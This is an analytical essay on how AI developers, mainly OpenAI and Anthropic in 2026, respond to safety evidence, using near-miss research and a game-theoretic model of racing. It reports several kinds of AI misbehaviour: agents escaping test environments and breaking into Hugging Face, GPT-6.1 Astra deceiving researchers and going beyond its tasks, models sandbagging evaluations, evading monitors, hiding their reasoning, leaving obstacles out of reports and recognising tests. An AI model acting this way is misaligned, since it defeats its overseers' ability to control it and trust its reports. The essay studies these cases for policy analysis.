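Karnofsky, a relative newcomer to Anthropic, says he led the effort to drop its pause commitment. If personal responsibility for past decisions were the main obstacle to stopping, a newcomer should have been among those most willing to keep the commitment. His belief that a pause would do little good seems to explain his position better. He is an imperfect example because of his history with these policies, and the founders may have had their own reasons for approving the change. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 under two of its co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, so leaders can interrupt work for which they are responsible. We can't know whether someone else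 would have stopped it earlier.

The weak replications are another reason to doubt that Staw's result holds for AI developers. Even if it does, contracts and competition may matter so much more that personal responsibility makes no visible difference.

Researchers could test the prediction by recording whether the person who decided how to respond to each serious finding had also approved the program. They would then compare levels of response among people who faced similar evidence and contracts. Changes of leadership would be especially useful, because a successor inherits the contracts without having made the original decision. But boards often appoint new leaders because they want a change, so researchers would have to exclude successors hired to end the program.

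## When has safety evidence made AI developers stop or change course?

OpenAI's leaders interrupted the company's training program in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. One possible explanation is Prediction 5, which states that near misses reassure people and visible harm changes their behavior, but that the change fades. The research behind this prediction comes mostly from spaceflight, aviation and natural disasters, where researchers can study both accidents and near misses.

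### Why a lucky escape can reassure

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on, at the risk of a dust storm wrecking it, or stop and protect it. Participants who were told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on than those who weren't, although the stated chance of failure was the same. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the same probability feel less dangerous.

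People also judge managers more kindly after a near miss than after a failure. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe an experiment in which business students, NASA employees and contractors read about a manager who skipped checks on a spacecraft because time was short. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another it survived a design flaw only because the sun happened to be in the right position, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success.

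A harmless ending does carry some information, but usually much less than the near miss itself. Suppose a manager thinks a test environment is equally likely to be sound or fragile. Agents escape from a sound environment in 2% of tests and from a fragile one in 20%. An escape ends harmlessly 99% of the time if the environment is sound and 80% of the time if it is fragile. After one harmless escape, the chance that the environment is fragile is

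*(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.89*

The escape alone would raise the chance from 50% to 91%, and the harmless ending would then lower it only to 89%. A manager who ignored the escape and considered only the ending would feel slightly safer, lowering the estimate from 50% to 45%.

How people respond to a near miss therefore depends largely on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

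Something similar seems to happen in real companies. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analyzed records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. So the first part of prediction 5 is too broad, because companies can learn from a near miss when the danger is obvious.

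### What failed rockets taught, and for how long

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how organizations that launch rockets into orbit learn from failure and from success. Launches suit this comparison because nearly every attempt has a clear result. Madsen and Desai estimated how an organization's past successes and failures affected its later performance. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failure faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their earlier experience.

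An organization may do better after a failure only because its luck has returned to normal, which weakens this kind of evidence. A rocket failure is also much harder to miss than a failing AI safeguard, which may go unnoticed until someone checks it.

The space shuttle program shows how differently an organization can respond to a warning and to a disaster. In October 2002, foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster rocket. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers asked for a study of the foam but let its deadline slip past the next two launches. Columbia was the second of those launches, and foam damage destroyed it in February 2003. NASA then grounded the fleet for almost two and a half years.

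Even lessons from serious harm can fade. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that drug companies paid more attention to safety after serious errors but later shifted back toward other goals. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) measured how quickly American households forget floods. The number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9% in communities that had just flooded, then returned to its earlier level over roughly nine years. AI developers change their staff and products much faster than households change homes, so they might forget sooner, but nobody has measured this.

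### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, which helps separate the effects of the break-in from those of the Astra results. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

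OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It disclosed the pause on August 18 without giving the dates. In a September 1 post, the company said the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and that staff used the time to secure the training infrastructure and expand monitoring.

On the evening of August 6, after a few days of strong test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills. It announced this the next day and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

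Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This may be true of the rules aimed at Astra, but it is harder to accept for the two-week pause, given what the company wrote in September.

The pauses ended fairly quickly. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It restarted that run on August 28, at most about five and a half weeks after it had linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but its post does not cite alignment results from the smaller runs as a reason for restarting. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

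OpenAI described the cost of securing its research as "great" but gave no total, and its new monitoring is a continuing expense. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* takes this expense as an honest sign of how much risk remains, because nobody spends a fifth of their computing power on a problem they think they have solved. The reasoning is sound, although "a fifth" slightly overstates the expense, since OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to the work being monitored.

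### What the Critical level required

OpenAI had set the Critical threshold well before Astra existed, but it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. The 2025 framework points to detailed guidelines for the level below, High. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI wrote only that it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. It therefore had to set the safeguard standard while it was trying to make Astra meet it.

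OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra within a day of the finding, so the rule may have required almost no pause. The company paused more work than the rule clearly required. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully increase and OpenAI stays more careful than the rival. OpenAI did not rely on this exception in its posts announcing the finding, the pause or the release.

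On September 1, the company announced both that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It gave several reasons for confidence:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.
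- Automated monitors check Astra whenever it uses tools for customers, and can stop it.
- Only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

These are substantial improvements, and the last two do not depend on the model behaving well. The perfect score of zero in the Hugging Face test is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, at least when staff told it to evade monitoring. Transformer quotes a person who works on monitoring at OpenAI as being "very worried" that the model was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. Neither shows that Astra cheated on this test, but both make its score weaker evidence that the model is safe.

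The security adviser John Strand was more critical. He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that the people now adding safeguards had warned everyone else about the need for them more than a year earlier. His complaint about the timing is fair, but it does not show that the August measures were insincere, since people often act on a familiar warning only after something goes wrong.

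### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against inertia, because the company acted before anyone outside it could use the model. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 as a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

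The model failed to meet a standard that OpenAI had recently raised. After the break-in, the company began to require more evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, so the incident may have contributed to the September decision.

The company's commercial interests may also have favored cancellation, since a model that deceives its users and ignores their instructions is a poor product. Canceling it probably cost the company less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. Still, a company under pressure to release on time could have launched the canceled model with a warning and promised to fix it later.

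OpenAI cancelled one version but continued the line of models. On October 26, it published a safety report on another 6.1 model, Terra (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after confirming the cancellation. On the scale of responses, the September decision was a delay, because customers waited a few weeks longer for an improved Astra and the company's aims stayed the same.

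GPT-6.2 Astra again met the Critical level for cyberattack skills. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that met the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In the safety report, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet and that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Checking whether OpenAI held to its September standard would require scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests.

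OpenAI fixed one problem before the November release because outsiders found it. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, received early access on October 26. An early variant with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. OpenAI also supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard.

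| Evidence | OpenAI's decision | Known cost | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Stopped risky uses of models in research, and paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks of that training, plus slower research | Pause |
| Astra might be Critical, August | Stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter rules | Delays to development and release | Pause, for part of the work |
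| Both of these, and rapid research progress | Held its largest planned run until August 28 | At most about five and a half weeks | Pause |
| Deception and unauthorized actions by GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Canceled the release | A planned October launch | Delay |
| Missing refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra, October | Supplied a corrected variant | No announced delay | Local fix |

None of these decisions amounted to a change of strategy. OpenAI kept building more capable models throughout, and expected to go on doing so.

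### One shock, several developers

Other developers also heard about the break-in. If visible harm changes behavior mainly by making companies fear a similar accident, rivals should have become more careful too, as airlines did after one another's accidents. If it changes behavior mainly through blame, the company at fault should have responded much more strongly than the others.

Anthropic responded to the news without pausing. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, it disclosed three incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI admitted its role, and later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for more. Both companies also slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first.

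Anthropic had some grounds for treating its case differently from OpenAI's. It found its own incidents by reviewing old records, whereas Hugging Face had announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organizations' systems, so the cases differed less in harm than in response. Anthropic also told the UK AI Security Institute that its monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents, which makes its confidence look less justified.

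There is much less evidence about Google and Meta. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but this is too general to show how far back Google or Meta searched, how quickly either disclosed what it found, or whether either stopped any work. Axios also wrote that all the leading companies had signed a letter about "pacing" the development of AI, but signing a letter does not count as a response on the scale used here.

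A proper comparison of companies would record when each incident happened, when staff found it, when they told the affected organization and when they told the public. It would also need to record how much each company had searched for incidents, because a developer that reviews millions of transcripts will find more than one that waits for complaints, and may look more dangerous.

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that news of harm makes AI developers more cautious, and that being blamed for the harm makes them considerably more so. OpenAI stopped training after its accident, the best-known one, while Anthropic responded to that accident by looking harder for problems. With only two companies, the difference could also reflect their safeguards or how their leaders think.

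### Harm, thresholds, scrutiny or the law?

Visible harm best explains OpenAI's broadest measures. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and that only one escape led to the break-in at Hugging Face. When agents had compromised only a shared service inside the company, staff restarted the tests within days. OpenAI stopped much more work after another business was harmed. It also knew more by then, so the harm may explain only part of the difference.

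The threshold explains the response to Astra better. No one had reported any harm from Astra, and OpenAI says the model had no part in the break-in. Because the rule was written in advance, staff could classify the result and had a reason to act within a day. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". We cannot know whether OpenAI would have been as cautious if it had got the result in June, before the break-in. The threshold alone was also a limited constraint, because the company could decide which safeguards were good enough.

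Outside scrutiny had its clearest effect on a small problem, the missing refusals that SecureBio found. It probably also mattered after the break-in, because OpenAI could have treated the July escape as another internal outage if Hugging Face had not noticed an intruder and announced it. The effects of scrutiny and harm are hard to separate in that case, since harm to outsiders also gives them a reason to investigate.

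Legal exposure is the hardest cause to assess, partly because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the incident, according to The Next Web. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models. In an interview republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, urged Congress to pass it that year, saying that models were already hacking other companies. This pressure gave OpenAI a reason for restraint, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the training pause.

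The federal government had influenced an earlier release without any new law. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company at first gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the government had asked it to. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. This is some evidence that officials did not force that delay, although a company may volunteer what it expects officials to demand.

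The break-in was probably the main reason for the training pause, and the threshold was the main reason for the extra restrictions on Astra. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of test results, which it judged against a standard it had tightened after the break-in. Researchers could separate these causes better if a model reached another Critical threshold when no recent accident was in the news.

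### Has the change faded?

For prediction 5, the break-in at Hugging Face counts as visible harm because agents entered another company's systems and that company had to respond. It was also a near miss for something worse. Treated as harm, the break-in supports the prediction, because OpenAI made a local fix after the internal compromise in early July but paused training after the break-in. But the prediction is wrong if it means that only harm can lead a developer to stop. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra based on test results.

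It is too early to test the claim that such changes fade. By December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in. The pause was temporary, as OpenAI had always said, and the company had resumed its largest run and was releasing new models every few weeks. The safeguards had not visibly weakened. OpenAI had extended its monitoring from research to customers' use of Astra, and had canceled a release two months after the incident.

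Monitoring is the best place to look for signs that safety measures are weakening, because it uses computing power every day and nobody sees the accidents it prevents. If it works, managers may take the absence of accidents as proof that they can spend less on it. Outsiders could detect cutbacks if OpenAI regularly published how much of its work the monitors cover, how many serious alerts they raise and how often staff pause an activity in response. A fall in alerts alone would be ambiguous, because it could mean that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection.

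## Do leaders misread the evidence, or understand it and go on?

OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026. An outsider cannot tell from the restart alone whether its leaders had concluded that the danger was under control, or thought it was still serious and went ahead because their rivals had not stopped.

### Four explanations

A developer might continue after a warning for any of four reasons. Its leaders may misperceive the danger, believing it is smaller than the evidence available to them indicates, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. They may understand the danger but, because of incentives and competition, expect to lose more by stopping than by continuing. They may honestly disagree with their critics, having considered the evidence fairly and reached a lower estimate of the risk among the several it allows. Or they may know about a danger and deliberately conceal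 it by hiding or understating it.

| Explanation | Private beliefs | Public statements | Reaction to clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The danger is small or belongs to someone else | Sincere reassurance | Slow at first, then a real change of course |
| Incentives and competition | The danger is about as large as evaluators say | Often frank, with calls for rules that bind everyone | Little change unless rivals or penalties change |
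| Honest disagreement | The danger is smaller than critics say, for reasons leaders can give | The same reasons they give in private | Estimates move closer together, and actions follow |
| Deliberate concealment | The danger is larger than leaders admit | Reassurance that internal records contradict | Attempts to restrict or discredit the evidence |

Misperception and honest disagreement are hard to tell apart, because in both cases leaders sincerely think the risk is acceptable. The views of informed people with nothing at stake can help distinguish the two. If nearly all of these people disagree with the leaders, misperception is more likely than if they are divided.

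Both explanations can also be true of the same leader, since someone who would profit from a low estimate of the risk may come to believe it. Kaplan could separate cognition from incentives statistically because she had 71 firms to compare. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so her method would be hard to apply to them.

### Two developers who both see the danger

A simple game shows how two developers can fully understand a danger and still not pause. If both continue, each earns 10. If both pause, each earns 9, because the delay reduces earnings. If only one continues, it wins customers from the other and earns 16, while the one that paused earns 2.

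Both developers know that each developer who continues adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and that each would lose 100 in a disaster, whoever caused it. The expected loss to each is therefore 5 if only one continues and 10 if both do. The table subtracts this loss from earnings and lists A's result first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 9, 9 | −3, 11 |
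| A continues | 11, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B pauses, A gets 11 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −3 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 0, although each would have got 9 if both had paused.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", saying that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. They asked Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) then applied a term from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, to the developers' situation.

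Better information may not help. Suppose both developers first thought that each one's decision to continue added two percentage points to the risk, and a better evaluation then showed that it added five. The result each expects falls from 6 to 0, but both still continue because neither has a reason to act differently.

More generally, let *q* be the chance of disaster that each developer adds by continuing. Continuing is better for A if

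*16 − 100q > 9*, when B pauses, which means *q* is below 7%

*10 − 200q > 2 − 100q*, when B continues, which means *q* is below 8%

Both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race once *q* is above 0.5%, but below 7% neither will keep to a pause without some way to bind the other. Between 7% and 8%, each will pause if it is confident that the other will. Above 8%, each will pause whatever the other does. Evidence can therefore end the race without an agreement only if it reveals a danger far greater than the one that would justify a joint pause.

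A binding agreement changes the outcome by changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines a developer 4 for breaking a joint pause. If B pauses, A now gets 7 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −4 by continuing and −3 by pausing. Pausing is now better for A in both cases, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

The agreement also needs inspectors. If they caught only half of violations, the expected fine would fall to 2, and the regulator would have to set the fine above 6 to make pausing the better choice in both cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The companies may not be free to arrange this among themselves. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny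 may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

Unlike the two developers in the game, real ones decide repeatedly and can pause briefly without losing much. The game therefore explains why nobody stops for a year better than it explains OpenAI's two-week pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* includes a blunter objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "They could just stop." This is also true in the game, where A can pause and accept a loss of 3. When leaders say they would lose too much by stopping, that judgment partly reflects how much they are willing to lose.

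### Leaders who say the risk is grave

Many leaders of AI companies say publicly that the danger is serious, so it is unlikely that they have overlooked it. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

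In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He came to believe that development had to slow because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

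Critics doubt that such statements reveal what leaders believe. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives decided in 1953 to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination. As evidence, he notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. But this doesn't show that they were insincere, because people who sincerely wanted a joint pause would behave the same way in the game above.

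Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A company in the lead may gain from rules that keep rivals from overtaking it, even if its chief executive is sincerely worried.

Companies' actions against their own commercial interests are better evidence. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the 14-day wait and the one he wants required by law fits the competition explanation, because a leader who takes the danger seriously but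 fears losing ground would accept a longer delay if rivals had to accept it too. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors may not have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice.

A June 2026 Lawfare article reports that Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". In the game, this statement would be credible at a perceived risk between 7% and 8%, where each developer pauses once it can see that the other has. At a lower perceived risk, Anthropic would be tempted to continue while its rivals paused, and verification would not be enough without a penalty.

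Lobbying provides another test. If only competition keeps a company from acting more safely, it should welcome rules that bind everyone. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If a company opposes one workable rule after another, its leaders probably want something besides protection from less careful rivals, though they might have good reasons to oppose a particular bill or a patchwork of state laws.

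### Researchers and managers disagree about new models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a dispute within the two companies over unreleased models, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it.

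People at both companies debated whether to keep future models internal. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

These complaints support different explanations. Executives who are out of touch have misperceived the danger, whereas those who choose profits may understand it well. The disagreement among the insiders suggests that the evidence leaves room for honest dispute. Employees can see what an executive decides much more easily than what the executive believes, so their complaints are better evidence of a rift than of its cause. All the sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk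 to a reporter.

Both companies replied that they were prepared to accept delays. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's point is a good argument against the view that withholding models would solve the problem, but it also strengthens the case of employees who want training to stop.

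People can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about what to do, so their beliefs about the danger may not predict how they act. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed.

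A company could find out what divides its researchers and managers by showing both groups the same test results and asking, as separate questions, how likely serious harm is and whether the work should continue. If their estimates of harm differ, the dispute is at least partly about the evidence. If they agree about the harm but not about continuing, the dispute is about incentives, values or what rivals would do.

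### When a good result could mean two things

The evidence is often ambiguous because models can recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behavior in such a test may therefore not show how the model behaves elsewhere, a doubt the institute also raised about other recent Claude models.

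Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test cases. If every case is informative, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspects a test in 960 cases, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the same confidence level allows a misbehavior rate of up to about 7%. A manager who counts all 1,000 cases and a researcher who counts only 40 will get upper limits on the risk that differ by a factor of more than 20, even if both calculate correctly.

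The researcher may be too strict, since a model can consider whether it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, a reading of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked its belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure test awareness, but objects that it says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

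Bad results are open to dispute too, because a model may misbehave after inferring that the people in a test are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Without such a rule, a manager could accept every good result and blame the test for every bad one. A critic could do the reverse and reject all evidence that a model was safe. A company could prevent both by deciding before testing how much each kind of result will count.

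### What internal documents can show

Documents written before a controversy can show what people knew at the time, without the need to rely on their later explanations. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

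Meta can't have overlooked this behavior entirely, because someone described it in writing and others approved the text. The reviewers may still have misjudged it, perhaps because they were deciding which conversations a product could allow and never asked what a child should be exposed to. Gioia described similar blindness in his own work at Ford. Meta might also have wanted users to spend more time with its chatbots. The document shows what the company permitted, but not which of these reasons led it to do so.

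Messages made public in January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general give more support to the incentives explanation. According to Reuters, they show Meta's safety staff objecting to companion chatbots that could have romantic conversations with minors. If the warnings reached decision-makers, ignorance is a poor explanation for what followed. But the state selected the messages to support its case, and Meta accused it of cherry-picking.

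In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Three months before sending it, Altman had publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His private argument about competition was thus compatible with his public warning, but we cannot infer from a 2015 email how he interpreted a test result in 2026.

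Proving concealment would require an internal record showing that leaders believed a model was dangerous while they told the public it was safe. Keeping a document confidential is not enough, since companies have ordinary reasons to do so. Reports that some people within OpenAI resisted a wider Hugging Face investigation are disputed, and they would be relevant only if records confirmed them.

### Responsible employees and irresponsible companies

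A company can act irresponsibly even if nearly everyone in it means well. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on a forum about AI risk, starts with a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, destroying the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy. The first option therefore costs it 10% of its value on average and the second roughly 20%, so a company that cared only about money would choose the first.

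The essay then gives three ways this could happen even if all the employees would prefer to lose the market share. The first is hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only people who put it below 5% join, the staff's average estimate will be about 2.5%, and all of them will be sincere. Second, employees who object may expect the company to replace them with people who won't, so each stays quiet unless others speak up too. Third, a company can divide the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk, so that nobody sees the whole risk.

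The third mechanism resembles what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when nobody combined what different teams had seen. None of the three requires anyone to plan the outcome or the chief executive to misunderstand the evidence.

The essay offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't estimate how much each matters. The commenter leogao, who describes working at OpenAI, agreed that selective hiring was "very real" but thought that dividing up information probably played little part. In leogao's view, teams at large companies stop talking to each other by default. leogao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and said that most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. This is one insider's impression, and the October 2026 firings of Korbak and colleagues, whose cause is disputed, might now change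 the count.

Another commenter suggested that many employees support risky work because they expect a less responsible company to gain power if theirs fails. This could be a good reason at one company, but not at all of its rivals too, because only one of them can be the most responsible. The argument about irresponsible companies is also hard to disprove. If researchers find no sign of biased hiring, a critic can always say that the bias works in some less visible way, a danger the essay's author acknowledges in the discussion. To be useful, the argument has to predict something that researchers could fail to find, such as a difference in estimated risk between the people a company hires and equally qualified people who turn it down.

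### Which cases need a cognitive explanation?

OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, is the clearest case for a cognitive explanation. The leaders responsible did not recognize the agents' message board or its significance, so they could not have weighed the danger against a deadline. Pressure to finish the tests may explain why staff restarted them so quickly, but not why leaders thought the repair was enough.

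Cognition also helps explain the GPT-4o case, because testers had sensed a problem that the launch process had no category for. However, incentives also favored launching.

We don't need a cognitive explanation for the reply that OpenAI's executives gave the two employees who warned about poor monitoring, because anyone who knew the executives' incentives could have predicted it. We don't need one for Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause either, because competition and honest disagreement can explain it. Honest disagreement is also enough to explain why Anthropic and the UK institute gave different weight to better training as a reason for newer Claude models' good behavior.

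As the game shows, leaders can decide to keep building more capable AI without underestimating the danger. Their decision may still depend on what they believe rivals would do. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports. If he is wrong about China, leaders could understand the danger and still miss a chance to stop together because they misjudged their rivals.

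## How well can these factors predict a developer's next response?

It is easy to find a belief that explains a decision a company has already made. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while a question about monitoring was still open, and its view of itself as a company that learns by deploying could explain why. If it had held the model back, its mission to make AI benefit everyone would have explained that just as well. A forecaster has to give a probability before the decision, so the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

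Some forecasts based on attention and identity would probably have failed in 2026. A forecaster who knew how OpenAI's executives had answered the two employees' emails might have seen little chance of a training pause that summer. One who relied on identity might have expected Anthropic to pause before OpenAI did. But we can only guess at what these forecasts would have been, and guesses made after the event are unreliable.

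### Few companies and missing warnings

Forecasters have few companies to learn from. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers and counted only five as leaders in what their models can do. Findings from one company tend to resemble each other because the same few people handle them, so we learn less from ten findings from OpenAI than from one from each of ten companies.

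Outsiders mostly hear about the warnings a company regrets ignoring. Suppose a developer receives 100 serious warnings, acts on 70 and ignores 30. Six of the 30 become public after something goes wrong, but only two of the 70 become public, because prevented problems are rarely news. An outsider sees eight warnings, six of them ignored, and concludes that the company ignores 75% of serious warnings, when it ignores 30%.

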